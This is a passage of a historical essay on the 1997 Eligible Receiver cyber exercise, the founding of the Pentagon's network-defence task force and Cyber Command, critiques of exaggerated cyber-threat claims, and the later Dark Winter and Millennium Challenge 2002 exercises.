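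While they were still deciding, Minihan testified publicly about the exercise before the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs on 24 June. According to the hearing transcript, *Cyber Attack* (1998), he called the exercise a wake-up call but said that it had not been a full-scale or state-of-the-art campaign, and that a sophisticated enemy could bring better tools and more time. He distinguished between the "unstructured" threat from hackers, with Solar Sunrise as his example, and the "structured" threat from adversaries with money, intelligence support and long-term goals. He also suggested adding threats to information infrastructure to the definition of weapons of mass destruction.

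Fred Thompson, the committee's chairman, accepted the argument and said that "a handful of people can wreak major havoc". But his first questions were about the year 2000 problem, the risk that older software would fail when the date changed. The hearing gave the exercise a public audience, but it probably had little effect on the task force, since planning for it was already far along.

In the autumn of 1998, the services worked to limit the new commander's powers. Healey described the negotiations to his Air Force superiors in *Bullet Background Paper on Computer Network Defense-Joint Task Force CND-JTF* (14 October 1998). The Navy refused to agree to the charter because Air Force officers were to fill the top two posts. According to the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019), the Navy also objected to a rule that would automatically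 give the task force authority over the systems of any unit at the alert level INFOCON Bravo. Healey wrote that the regional commanders regarded orders about their networks as meddling in their theatres.

William Cohen, the secretary of defense, signed the charter on 4 December. Campbell became the first commander, with 23 authorised staff, so the department now had someone in charge. He had wanted "operational control" over the units that each service assigned to the task force, but got only "tactical control", a much weaker power that in practice depended on their consent. His successor, James Bryan, recalled that when he first called together the officers who ran those units, he "had no authority over any of them" and relied on goodwill.

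### Three explanations for the task force

Campbell gives most of the credit to the exercise. In 2012 he called it "the whole reason" the task force existed. Soon after the unit opened, Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999) reported him as saying that the task force grew out of the exercise and that Solar Sunrise had reinforced awareness. He is hardly neutral, but the dates support him, because Pace's meeting had started the search for a commander months before Solar Sunrise.

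Campbell doubted that the task force would have survived the services' resistance without the "top cover" from Hamre and Dennis Blair, the director of the Joint Staff. If the briefing is what persuaded Hamre, the exercise also helped the task force by gaining it its most important protector.

Pacific Command, one of the red team's main targets, also made changes. Its commander told Bryan, then his new communications chief, that he knew nothing about the subject but it seemed important. Bryan found that he had no way to see the condition of his own networks, so he set up a centre to monitor them. The command's operations staff took no interest at first.

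The delay after the exercise weakens this explanation. In an official history, the task force (called JTF-GNO in its last years) wrote that the response to Solar Sunrise showed that "once again no one took charge". The exercise had convinced people that they needed a commander, but eight months later the services' objections were still holding up the decision.

A second explanation is that the exercise prepared officials to understand the real intrusions of 1998. Healey's 1998 paper, written for colleagues rather than for posterity, supports this because it cites both events as examples of the lack of central control. The 1994 break-ins at Rome Laboratory also support it, since they did not lead to a joint command. The comparison is loose because the 1998 intruders hit many bases at once during a military crisis. Still, officials in 1998 already had a diagnosis and a set of options, which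 their predecessors in 1994 had lacked.

How much credit the exercise deserves depends partly on when Hamre asked who was in charge. Kaplan places the question at the briefing in the summer of 1997. *What Is a Cyber Warrior* places it shortly after the discovery of Solar Sunrise in 1998, as do Jason Healey and Karl Grindal in a summary for the Atlantic Council. Bryan, who was in the room, remembered leaving for Hawaii about a month later and serving there for about a year before Blair arrived to command. Blair was still at the Joint Staff while the task force was taking shape in 1998, so Bryan's memory fits the later date better. Hamre may have asked the question twice, since Campbell said that many meetings over the years had ended with it. If he asked it only in 1998, the popular story credits the exercise for a question that was partly prompted by the teenagers behind Solar Sunrise.

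The exercise may not have helped officials to read the incident correctly. In its script, hostile states attacked American networks during a crisis, and in February 1998 senior officials suspected Iraq. They also had a separate reason for suspicion, because the intrusions were routed through the Emirates, so it is hard to say whether the script influenced them. The exercise did help at least one participant to judge the incident better. Kalat writes in *Nervous System* that a member of the NSA's red team, who had planned a similar attack himself, thought the intrusions were too disjointed to come from a capable state.

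The third explanation is that change was coming anyway. The Joint Staff had created a defensive information warfare division in 1994, and each service had its own information warfare organisation by 1995. The Air Force's was the San Antonio centre that detected Solar Sunrise, and the Army's grew from 55 people to about 250 by October 1997. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told the Senate in 1998 that the commission's report and an accompanying intelligence estimate had prompted much of the new activity in government and industry. Tenet's own agencies had produced the estimate, and he was describing the whole government rather than the Pentagon. But he had no obvious reason to play down the exercise, which he praised in the same statement.

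The commission explains some results better than the exercise does. The FBI set up its National Infrastructure Protection Center in February 1998 in response to the commission's recommendations, and in May Clinton's Presidential Decision Directive 63 made protecting critical infrastructure national policy. JTF-GNO's history presents the directive as a result of the exercise but misdates it to October 1997, which makes the reaction look much quicker than it was.

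The older projects explain a joint command less well. The services had their own units and resisted an outside commander, so further growth of this kind would have produced larger separate organisations. Even that growth was uncertain. In June 1998, a few weeks before the Joint Chiefs approved the task force, Air Force leaders decided to close the 609th squadron to save money and staff.

The second explanation best fits the evidence about the task force, though the word "correctly" should carry less emphasis. The exercise started the search for a commander, and Solar Sunrise made that search urgent enough to finish. The earlier units supplied much of the expertise, partly through Rhoads, who joined the new organisation.

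### From the task force to Cyber Command

Martelle writes that the exercise "led directly to the formation of what would eventually become" US Cyber Command. Strictly, this is a claim about the 1998 task force, and it is defensible, though it leaves out Solar Sunrise. A quick reader would take it as a claim about Cyber Command itself, which came eleven years and several reorganisations after the task force.

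| Organisation | Began | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Task Force–Computer Network Defense | December 1998 | Defending military networks |
| Joint Task Force–Computer Network Operations | April 2001 | Defence and, at first, attack |
| Joint Task Force–Global Network Operations (JTF-GNO) | June 2004 | Defending and managing networks, with attack under a separate command led by the NSA's director |
| US Cyber Command | Ordered in June 2009, took over from JTF-GNO in 2010 | Defence and attack together |

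U.S. Cyber Command does trace back to Eligible Receiver, and its account of its origins lists the exercise and the 1998 task force after the film *WarGames*. Campbell had expected a larger joint command to absorb the task force after two or three years. That took more than a decade, and another real intrusion happened first.

In October 2008, the NSA's defensive directorate discovered the first known breach of classified American military networks, and the agency had a software fix within a day. *What Is a Cyber Warrior* argues that this quick response, to a breach that JTF-GNO had not discovered, strengthened the NSA's case for putting both attack and defence under its authority. Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, announced Cyber Command the following June and said he intended the NSA's director to lead it. The 2008 breach is therefore a much more direct cause of Cyber Command than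 anything that happened in 1997. The exercise contributed by helping create one of the organisations that Gates merged into the new command.

### What did not change

The teenagers of 1998 got in because administrators had not fixed a known flaw. Kalat writes that Minihan had urged people to fix it and that nobody did, though he cites no evidence for this. Such lapses were common. An Air Force analysis of the following year found that most intrusions that gave someone complete control of a system followed a failure to obey security policies or warnings. Investigators could definitively call only 13% of these intrusions unpreventable.

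After the exercise, GAO auditors worked at defence sites from October 1997 to February 1999 and found weaknesses in every area of general computer controls that they examined. Password management had improved, but some users never had to change their passwords, and nothing stopped people from choosing easily guessed ones. On one system, 74 accounts could change program code without a supervisor's approval, twice as many as on GAO's earlier visit. The managers said only four people should have had that power. GAO withheld the names of the sites, so readers cannot tell from its results whether the commands that lost to the red team had done better than others.

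DISA was the exception, but it had been building a system of inspections for its own data centres since 1994, three years before the exercise. By the end of November 1998 it had completed 542 reviews and recorded 14,860 weaknesses. It reported that the centres had corrected 11,418 of them. GAO checked 55 of the weaknesses marked as fixed and found that about a quarter were still there. If that rate held throughout, the centres had corrected about 8,600, or 58% of the total, which was still much better than the rest of the department.

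The task force was designed to respond to attacks, so it could do little about the weak passwords and careless talk on the telephone that had let the red team in. "We don't fix computers," the chief of its operations division said in October 1999. DISA and the Joint Staff's communications directorate had wanted it to test defences and look for weaknesses before an attack, but the services strongly resisted this, Healey wrote. He agreed that such work was critical but did not think it belonged to the task force's "warfighting role". Its planners therefore filled it mainly with pilots and other combat officers, who they thought would have more credibility with commanders, and relied on DISA for technical help.

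Responsibility for prevention went mostly to offices with less power. DISA introduced an alert system that required every administrator in the department to acknowledge warnings and report on compliance. But up to 2001, the assurance programme that Hamre had approved in January 1998 never filled more than 16 of its 30 or more positions at once. Some defence officials told GAO that their organisations should keep managing their own security without it. After the NSA produced its remedy for the 2008 breach, the department took well over a year to install it on all its networks.

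## The case that Eligible Receiver was exaggerated, and the replies

In the autumn of 1998, some people outside the government doubted that Eligible Receiver had shown what officials said it had. George Smith, who wrote about computer viruses and hackers, made a detailed case in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor? Not Likely* (1998), published in the journal *Issues in Science and Technology*. "Electronic Pearl Harbor" was then a popular phrase in Washington for a devastating surprise attack on the country's computers.

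### Smith's argument

Smith agreed that military computers were unsafe, and wrote that much of the military practised computer security half-heartedly. But he objected to inferring catastrophe from break-ins, and he wanted officials to work on ordinary precautions instead of frightening scenarios.

Smith's main evidence was the Rome Laboratory case of 1994. British police arrested one of the intruders, 16-year-old Richard Pryce, who pleaded guilty to minor charges and paid a £1,200 fine. GAO had told Congress that the other was never caught, but police arrested him in 1996. He was Matthew Bevan, another young Briton, and prosecutors dropped his case in late 1997. The two had accomplished very little, despite the worry in Congress. Smith thought trained saboteurs would have the same trouble. To plant false orders or data that users would believe, they would have to know how those users worked,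 and he thought only an insider could tell them. But an insider could do the damage himself, if necessary by physically breaking the equipment.

Smith described Eligible Receiver as a scenario that officials had begun to treat as fact. The Pentagon would not publish its evidence, and he saw reasons not to take its word. Officials had repeated nonsense about computers before. In December 1996, an FBI magazine with 55,000 law enforcement readers had described several computer viruses that came from an April Fool's Day column. A government commission on secrecy, whose members included former intelligence chiefs, had warned of a virus in an email called "Penpal Greetings", a well-known hoax. Many of the most alarmed people also stood to gain from spending on computer security. Duane Andrews, the chairman of the Defense Science Board task force, was an executive at SAIC, which sold computer security,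 and his report recommended $580 million for private research and development in that field.

These points are stronger together, because outsiders could not check the results and had to rely on officials who lacked a good record of accuracy and had an interest in the money.

### The 250,000 intrusions

Smith's best example of a bad number was older than the exercise. Since 1996, newspapers and officials had repeated that hackers attacked Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995. Kenneth Bacon, the Pentagon's spokesman, eventually explained that DISA had received about 500 reports of incidents that year. DISA believed that only 0.2% of intrusions, or one in 500, led to a report, so it calculated:

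500 reports ÷ 0.002 = 250,000 intrusions

Only the figure of 500 was an actual count. Kevin Ziese, who had led the Rome Laboratory investigation, called the result bogus because the incidents included users' mistakes and harmless requests for information about other users.

The assumed rate matters more, because a small change in it greatly changes the estimate. In DISA's own test attacks, 267 of 38,000 attempts, or 0.7%, were reported. Dividing 500 reports by that rate gives about 71,000 attempts. When GAO published its findings, the Associated Press reported both the 250,000 attempts and a detection and reporting rate of about one in 150. Those figures are inconsistent, because 250,000 attempts at that rate would have produced nearly 1,700 reports. The same story put the number of successful attacks at 162,500, which is 65% of 250,000. That calculation assumes that ordinary hackers succeeded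 as often as DISA's specialists.

People stated the estimate with more certainty as they repeated it. At the June 1998 hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, Thompson still said "as many as" 250,000 and called it an estimate. Minutes later, Tenet told the committee that the systems "were attacked a quarter of a million times". He also said DISA had run its 38,000 tests in 1995 alone, though they had begun in 1992. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that former senator Sam Nunn used 250,000 as a yearly rate, and the magazine added that the number was by then thought to be approaching 500,000.

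Smith was right about this figure. Attacks could still have been common, because even 71,000 would be a lot and nobody knew the true reporting rate. The error is a good reason to distrust the officials' statistics, but not to doubt that the red team got in, because the exercise didn't depend on the number.

### The 911 message

Smith's most specific criticism was of the exercise's scripted attack on emergency telephone lines. The NSA planners imagined an email telling as many people as possible that the 911 system had a problem. People would call 911 to find out, and their calls would overload it.

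The NSA's account confirms that the planners assumed this reaction. *Defense Exercises Test U.S. Ability to Deter Cyber Attack* (Ellis, 1998) describes a briefing at the Capitol by Ellie Padgett, deputy chief of the NSA office that had supplied the red team. Padgett called this phase a simulation and said the team had relied on "human nature" to make people call. Nobody sent the message, and Padgett did not estimate how many people would have to believe it or how many calls a city's system could take.

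Smith replied that people would expect to hear of such a failure on television, that many internet users had learned to recognise hoaxes, and that many poor city residents who relied on 911 had no internet access. Their lack of access reduces the number of possible callers, but they would still suffer if other people blocked the lines. Smith also described the goal as a nationwide collapse, but the Department of Defense slides show regional attacks on nine places, and overloading one city's lines would take far fewer calls.

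Smith's own examples also weaken his case. If former intelligence chiefs could believe in "Penpal Greetings", plenty of ordinary people might have believed an email about 911. But believing the email is far short of phoning at the same moment as thousands of others. Smith was right that the planners had assumed the result, but he did not show that it was impossible.

### The power grid

The Joint Staff's slides label the attack on power and telephones "Simulated, but based on assessed vulnerabilities". In the script, the attackers used knowledge from public sources to enter through SCADA systems, the networks utilities use to monitor and control distant equipment. The slides mark the next phase, against military networks, as "Actual", so military audiences could see which part was real.

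The public received an imprecise account of the exercise. Government Executive's *Demo shows hackers could cripple military networks* (1998), summarising a Washington Times report that relied on NSA officials, said the exercise had "proved" that hackers could easily shut down the national grid within days. Bacon was more careful at a briefing on 16 April 1998, published as the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998). He declined to make "apocalyptic statements about the electrical grid", though he added that hackers could have a dramatic effect on it. Smith did not accept Hamre's remark that the team had to "prove that they knew how" as proof, because the Pentagon would not say what the team had shown or who had judged it.

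Other specialists at the time took the weakness seriously but gave it less weight. The *Electric Power Risk Assessment*, written for the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advised the president, rated electronic intrusion as an emerging but "relatively minor" threat to the grid. It also found that many of the automated devices in substations, where utilities switch and transform power, were poorly protected. The planners of the exercise therefore had a real weakness to build on, but an attacker would have needed several more steps to cause a national blackout.

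On 23 December 2015, hackers did cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. Months earlier, they had used emails with infected attachments to get into the companies' office networks, where they stole passwords and learned how the control systems worked. On the day, they used the companies' controls remotely to open circuit breakers at about thirty substations. They also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with bogus calls so that customers could not report the failure. Crews closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

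The Ukrainian attack is evidence against part of Smith's argument. The attackers gained the knowledge he thought only an insider could provide, and as far as anyone has established, they did so from outside. They got in through the office networks and then used the control systems to cut the power, whereas the 1997 script had attackers getting in through the control systems. They also blocked telephone lines, though with calls they generated themselves rather than calls from worried citizens.

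The attack on Ukraine's grid does not show that the NSA team could have done the same in 1997, when utilities had fewer connections between their offices and their controls. It also does not support the claim about the whole American grid, because a well-resourced group prepared for months and caused only a regional blackout that lasted hours. The political half of the scenario is not supported either. Padgett said the exercise was meant to test whether an enemy could change American foreign policy without military force, and the slides describe the blackouts as a way to create public pressure, but Ukraine did not visibly change its policy towards Russia after its blackout. The planners were right about the type of attack, but in 1998 the larger claims went well beyond their evidence, and Smith had good reason to reject them.

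### The live break-ins

Smith said much less about the attack on military networks, the part that really happened. He wrote only that the Pentagon had been vague about the methods. By then Bacon had said publicly that the exercise found serious weaknesses, and Minihan had told the Senate that the team "successfully penetrated" defence networks. Both officials had an interest in the matter, so Smith could reasonably have asked for more evidence. But people inside the department had better evidence in Sare's photographs and recordings. Staff also spent weeks restoring the damaged systems, which is further evidence that the attack was real.

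Bacon said the team had attacked only unclassified systems. A later press account, *Bracing for guerrilla warfare in cyberspace*, reported that the team gained full control of 36 of the department's 40,000 networks. That is 0.09%, which is probably the source of the tenth of a percent that Hamre gave Frontline. The result still matters, because the targets included some of the most important headquarters in the armed forces, and an attacker could disrupt a military operation without breaking into all 40,000 networks. But because the targets were chosen for their importance, the result is weak evidence about the other networks.

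Smith's point about inside knowledge is partly right here, because NSA officers helped the team by searching the rubbish on military sites. But the team got passwords by telephone without inside help. The officers who received altered messages noticed the changes, so it is clearer that the team caused distrust than that it deceived anyone. Smith's criticisms limit what officials could claim about this phase, but they don't disprove the break-ins.

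Smith had good reason to suspect salesmanship. Bacon said that raising awareness had been "the point" of the exercise, although the official aims concerned planning and coordination, and he went on to mention $3.6 billion for computer security over the fiscal years 1999 to 2002. An interested party can choose which results to publicise and describe them in alarming terms, but an officer did read out his password, and the NSA's wish for a bigger budget does not change that. Smith sensibly proposed that an independent group, with no financial ties to security companies, assess the threat and publish its results. Finding members would have been hard, since most people with the necessary skills worked for the government or sold to it. Some of the Air Force specialists who had dealt with the Rome intruders left to sell their software back to the department.

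A reader who replied in the Forum section of *Issues in Science and Technology* (1999) agreed with Smith that computer security would remain a major concern and that hoaxes might well spread better than real viruses, but thought Smith had played down the threat. Neither could settle how serious the threat was, because the evidence was secret.

### Secrecy and the released records

Because the evidence was secret, only officials with clearance could check it. They could hear the recordings, recognise the offices involved and ask their own staff whether the damage was real. Outsiders were told only that proof existed and that they could not see it. An agency would have said the same whether its evidence was excellent or nonexistent, so the statement did not help outsiders judge whether the damage was real.

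Secrecy also affected which parts of the exercise outsiders heard about. Padgett could describe the 911 message in public because it was invented, and describing it exposed no working system. The methods used in the live attack and the names of the people who fell for them were more sensitive. Critics therefore had the most detail about the part with the weakest evidence, and it was natural for them to judge the rest by it.

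Access to classified information did not guarantee careful judgement either. Thompson had received a classified briefing the day before the Senate hearing, but Tenet described it as covering who might attack the United States, so it may not have included any technical results from the exercise. Both Thompson and Senator Joseph Lieberman relied heavily on the witnesses' rank. Thompson told Tenet and Minihan that when the heads of their agencies used words like "urgent", it spoke for itself. Lieberman thanked them for "confirming our own intuitive fears".

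Doubts about the exercise lasted for years. In 2004 a contributor to Wikipedia's *Talk:Eligible Receiver 97* found three web pages that treated it as fake or propaganda, but also a CNN page and Minihan's testimony that treated it as real. The contributor asked someone more knowledgeable to decide. In 2015 Sobczak quoted a scholar who called the exercise "a myth that functions even without proof".

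By then a few records were coming out. Sobczak obtained the Joint Staff's tasking message through a freedom-of-information request. The National Security Archive's own requests had produced only heavily redacted briefing slides, but its researchers later came across Sare's eight documents in the Pentagon's online reading room. Martelle identified Sare as the requester by matching the case number to a log of requests. Campbell secured the after-action video. Abernethy said that "politics and agendas" had blocked most of the group's efforts.

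The documents published in 2018 make it very hard to argue that the exercise was invented. They also support Smith's complaint about mixing fact with script, since they include the hostages and the hijacked ship, which he could not have known about. Outsiders still can't check the technical findings, because the Pentagon withheld about half of the 26 pages of Department of Defense briefing slides, including four that should have contained the account of what happened. The National Security Archive's *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)* (2021) introduced more records, released that February. One report described a conflict between the department's shrinking technical staff and the growing area they had to defend. A senior defence official called the exercise the most interesting and challenging "in a long, long time", which shows that insiders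 took it seriously but doesn't prove anything about the power grid.

Publication has not ended the confusion between the phases. In the essay that accompanied the 2018 documents, Martelle wrote that the red team had "demonstrated the ability to compromise civilian infrastructure networks", although the Joint Staff's slides had marked the infrastructure attacks as simulated.

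## Four staged warnings from 2001 to 2012 and their results

Eligible Receiver combined a live attack with a script, and critics mostly objected to the script. Over the next fifteen years, American officials and researchers staged other warnings that differed in how much was live and how much was scripted. The first was about smallpox and had no live component.

### Dark Winter, June 2001

On 22 and 23 June 2001, the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense and three other institutes ran a tabletop exercise at Andrews Air Force Base in which a group of mostly former senior officials played the National Security Council. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president. David Gergen, who had worked for four presidents, played the national security adviser, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself.

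*Dark Winter* (2001), a script by the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, begins on 9 December 2002 with a National Security Council meeting about Iraqi troops near the Kuwaiti border. The president turns instead to news that doctors in Oklahoma City have found smallpox, which no longer exists in nature and kills at least 30% of the people who catch it. The players learned the rest from briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and television clips. Routine vaccination had stopped in the United States in 1972, and the briefers estimated that 80% of Americans could now catch the disease. The country had 12 million doses of vaccine. Oklahoma's governor, Frank Keating, wanted to promise one to each of the state's 3.5 million citizens within 72 hours, which would have used 29% of the national supply on a state with 20 confirmed cases. According to the Center for Health Security, as the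 Johns Hopkins group is now called, the disease had reached 25 states and 15 other countries by the end of the game's thirteen days.

Most of the people the organisers hoped to persuade did not take part. In *Unprepared*, a study of how governments prepare for health emergencies, Lakoff writes that biodefence advocates had to convince officials of a threat that had never materialised, and that they developed the exercise as a teaching tool. Most of the players no longer held office, but Congress would listen to them. On 23 July Nunn told a House hearing that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency".

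Critics focused on the organisers' assumption that each person with smallpox would infect about ten others. In the scenario, terrorists had infected 3,000 people in shopping malls in three cities. On the last day, the players saw a worst-case projection of 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by the fourth generation of the disease. If the 3,000 are the first generation and each case infects *r* others, the fourth generation has 3,000 × *r*³ cases, and the total so far is 3,000 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³).

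| People infected by each case (*r*) | Cases in the fourth generation | Total cases | Deaths at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000,000 | 3,333,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 375,000 | 468,000 | 140,000 |
| 3 | 81,000 | 120,000 | 36,000 |
| 0.85 | 1,800 | 9,600 | 2,900 |

At a rate of 3, the outbreak is about 28 times smaller than at 10. It would still be one of the worst disasters in American history, but a government could plausibly trace and vaccinate the contacts of 120,000 people. If the rate is below 1, the disease dies out.

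Late in 2001, modellers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) led by Martin Meltzer assumed that each case infected 3 others, and thought the historical average was lower. That December, two British modellers, Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, estimated 3.5 to 6 for a population with almost no immunity. The Dark Winter briefers, however, told the players that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others. Numbers that high did occur, usually when a patient lay undiagnosed in a hospital, so they fit the start of a bad outbreak better than its whole course.

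Tara O'Toole, who played a deputy health secretary, replied with two fellow organisers in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002). They argued that few people were now immune, that doctors who had never seen smallpox would recognise it late, and that planning on a lower rate would be unreasonably optimistic. This is a fair defence of a rate of 10 for the first generation of cases but a poor one for the fourth, because by then every doctor in the country would be looking for the rash. The million deaths require the rate to hold three times in a row while isolation and vaccination achieve almost nothing.

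The organisers had drawn on the Yugoslav outbreak of 1972, in which one man infected 38 people. But that outbreak ended at 175 cases, after the authorities isolated contacts and vaccinated about 18 million people. The anthropologist Ronald Barrett criticised the comparison because most of the victims were poor Kosovan Albanians with little public health care. He thought the exercise distracted officials from causes such as poverty and poor health care by concentrating on violence and the immediate response to it.

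Duffy, who published a shortened version of the exercise in Backwoods Home Magazine, described the projection as if it had happened in the game. He wrote that a million Americans were dead within seven weeks, but the scenario had about 1,000 deaths when the game stopped.

By June 2003 the United States had enough smallpox vaccine for everybody, but it is unclear how much the Dark Winter exercise contributed. Its script mentions a CDC contract for 40 million new doses, with deliveries from 2004, so officials had been worried enough to order vaccine before the exercise took place. Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine, reports that relatively few people heard about the exercise at first and that most of those who did were not very alarmed. Soon after the September 11 attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the videotapes and asked for a briefing. Within weeks of the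 attacks, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators, and five people died. That November the health department ordered another 155 million doses, for $428 million.

Policy scholars usually credit the attacks. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, a comparison of American and South Korean institutions, treats September 11 and the anthrax letters as "twin focusing events", and *The US Military Commitment to Vaccine Development* likewise dates the armed forces' renewed concern about smallpox to them. The timing supports this, because nothing comparable to the November order happened in the eleven weeks between the exercise and September 11. The attacks explain the choice of smallpox less well, since the hijackers used aircraft and anthrax does not spread from person to person. Dark Winter gave frightened officials a specific next attack to prepare for, one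 with a contagious disease and with Iraq in the background. It probably helped make smallpox the top priority, although the earlier contract shows that the disease was already a concern.

The vaccination campaign went much worse than the purchases. In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered smallpox vaccination for about half a million military personnel and offered it to a similar number of health workers, with up to 10 million emergency workers to follow. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* reports that about 500,000 military personnel and 40,000 health workers were vaccinated. The health workers were volunteers, although the review describes vaccination as compulsory for both groups. More than nine in ten of the health workers the government had hoped to reach in the first stage did not take part.

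People had reasons to refuse the smallpox vaccine. It was an old vaccine with known dangers, and in March 2003 doctors began reporting heart inflammation and a few fatal heart attacks among people who had recently had it. Congress did not pass a compensation scheme for injured volunteers until the end of April. By then American troops had occupied Iraq and found no smallpox. A nurse could reasonably refuse to take a small personal risk to guard against an attack that existed only in scenarios. The exercise and the attacks had persuaded the people who could buy vaccine, but the campaign also needed the consent of hundreds of thousands of people who had seen neither the tapes nor the intelligence.

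### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge was planned as a large experiment in joint warfare, not as a warning. Congress ordered it, and the U.S. Joint Forces Command spent more than two years preparing it. From 24 July to 15 August 2002, about 13,500 people fought a fictional war set in 2007, using computer simulations at 17 sites and real troops at nine. The experiment cost $250 million.

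The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations" and the concepts behind it. One was effects-based operations, which meant using every kind of national power, not only force, to change an enemy's behavior. Another was operational net assessment, a database that described the enemy as connected systems whose weak points a commander could find. The audience was the secretary of defense and the service chiefs, who would decide what to adopt.

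General William Kernan, who ran the command, chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, to lead the red team. Van Riper's forces belonged to a Gulf state that *Iran Encounter Grimly Echoes ’02 War Game* (Shanker, 2008) describes as a composite of Iran and Iraq. American forces, the blue team, moved a fleet into the Gulf and sent an ultimatum with eight demands and a deadline of 27 July. Van Riper concluded that the blue team would attack whatever he did, so he attacked first. He sent his most sensitive orders by courier instead of radio, and his airfields signalled to pilots with lights. His forces attacked with missiles from land, ships and aircraft and, at the same time, a swarm of speedboats, some carrying explosives. Van Riper told Shanker that it was all over in five or perhaps ten minutes.

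Accounts differ on how many ships he sank. Shanker gives 16 major warships, including an aircraft carrier. Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, gives 19 ships. The umpires counted four ships as sunk, none of them a major warship or amphibious ship, and restored the rest.

#### The charge of rigging

Van Riper complained in writing before the exercise ended. Sean Naylor made the complaint public on 16 August in an Army Times article, part of which is reproduced in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008). Van Riper's own report stayed secret for 22 years. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of it, after reviews by five agencies.

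The report, Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), is dated 12 August and is more specific than the word "rigged" suggests. He wrote that the umpires had worked out the fleet's losses backwards from the minimum number of ships that the blue team needed to carry on. He also listed what his side could not do:

- Between nine at night and nine in the morning his forces could not start a fight, although under rules issued on 29 July the blue team could.
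- The controllers had moved the blue fleet into the Gulf by a jump in time, so he could not mine its route or fire on it from merchant ships.
- He could not use chemical weapons, which he regarded as his side's most important advantage.
- From 29 July the exercise director sent orders straight to his chief of staff. One set told the air-defence units which radars to switch on so that American aircraft could destroy them.

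The blue team also had weapons that did not exist. By Van Riper's count, it fired 67 more missile interceptors than would have been available in 2007, even if the first batch had arrived a year early. In August, when the blue team could not gather enough force to take four islands, the controllers had the defenders of two surrender. The blue team could not find the red commander either, so the controllers gave it his location every day until his death, which they had scheduled for 9 August. Van Riper concluded that the result was "preordained from at least 31 July" and that the exercise could only count as training.

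#### The command's defence

At a Pentagon briefing on 17 September, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Kernan said Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. An exercise shows commanders how ready their forces are, whereas this experiment was meant to test the command's concepts. Real troops were waiting, and the command had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours. If the red team had contaminated the landing area with a persistent chemical, a real commander would have waited or gone elsewhere, but Kernan could do neither. He denied that anyone had fixed the outcome in advance.

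Micah Zenko, who has written a book about red teams, partly agreed. He told Jones that the command had a large, complicated event to run and that the live exercises could not have continued realistically without a fleet. Restoring the ships was therefore defensible. A reporter who questioned Kernan had already heard that this happens in war games.

Kernan also questioned how realistic the sinking was. Rules for real shipping off the American coast required the live ships to keep to certain lanes, and the computers moved the simulated fleet to match. This put the simulated fleet within sight of the enemy's shore, when the Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The command had also switched off the ships' automatic defences in the model because they kept attacking civilian traffic.

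Van Riper's report answers part of this. A retired naval officer with thirty years' experience in surface warfare had assessed the damage for him. When the officer learned that the model prevented the fleet from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft, he removed every hit from those missiles and found that only one of the lost ships, the cruiser *Antietam*, would have survived. His correction does not account for the fleet's position, and it may not cover all the defences that Kernan meant. The number of ships sunk is therefore weak evidence of what Iran could have done to a real fleet.

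The blue staff had evidence for a surprise attack but did not expect one. This failure did not depend on the model, and it is a more useful lesson than the sunken carrier. On 15 July a blue intelligence summary noted that red aircraft were training over water in a way that fitted a simultaneous missile strike on an important ship. On 26 July about two-thirds of the aircraft Van Riper planned to use flew a rehearsal, and he saw no reaction.

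The defence is weakest for the period after 29 July. If time is short, controllers may have to script events, but they cannot then use those events to show that a concept works. Kernan came close to admitting this. He said that the command had forced a late raid on a weapons site to see how quickly staff could plan it, and that this mattered more than whether the commander would win. He also regretted having promised "free play" in July. According to Jones, he had told reporters then that Van Riper had a chance to win.

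In its 752-page official report, which became public about ten years later, the U.S. Joint Forces Command conceded that it had constrained the red team's free play to the point where the end state was scripted, and that this had ensured a blue victory. The command also called the exercise a "major milestone" and, by Jones's account, described the loss of the carrier group as "moderately unsuccessful". The command and Van Riper ultimately agreed that the end state had been scripted but disagreed about whether that mattered.

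#### What had changed by 2004

Nextgov's *Assessing the challenge* (2002) reported that General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had said during the exercise that it would affect the department's doctrine, training and organisation "like nothing else we've ever done". The outside review by the Defense Science Board (2003), the advisory body that had asked for a permanent red team in 1996, was less enthusiastic. The board examined only the results, from short presentations. Its members liked the new headquarters arrangement, in which a few dozen specialists had quickly turned a single service's staff into a joint one. They did not think the experiment had taught anyone much about carrying out effects-based operations, and they had trouble understanding what operational net assessment was. They also complained that the command had not separated what happened from its own opinions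 about it.

A year after Van Riper's red team sank the fleet in the exercise, the command briefed the board on the results without making his warning clear. The red team's whole plan had been to keep American forces out of the region, but the board remarked that it could not tell from the presentations to what extent the exercise had included an enemy trying to do so.

The board did recommend aggressive red teams at every stage of future experiments. In a separate study, it urged the Pentagon to set up several more. Inside Defense's summary of that study mentions the lessons of recent wars but not the war game. Effects-based operations stayed in use until 2008, when General James Mattis, the command's new head, told his staff to drop the term and most of the ideas. The Pentagon closed the command in 2011. Two people who had worked on the red side wrote in War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for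 Wargaming* that the command's credibility never recovered from Millennium Challenge.

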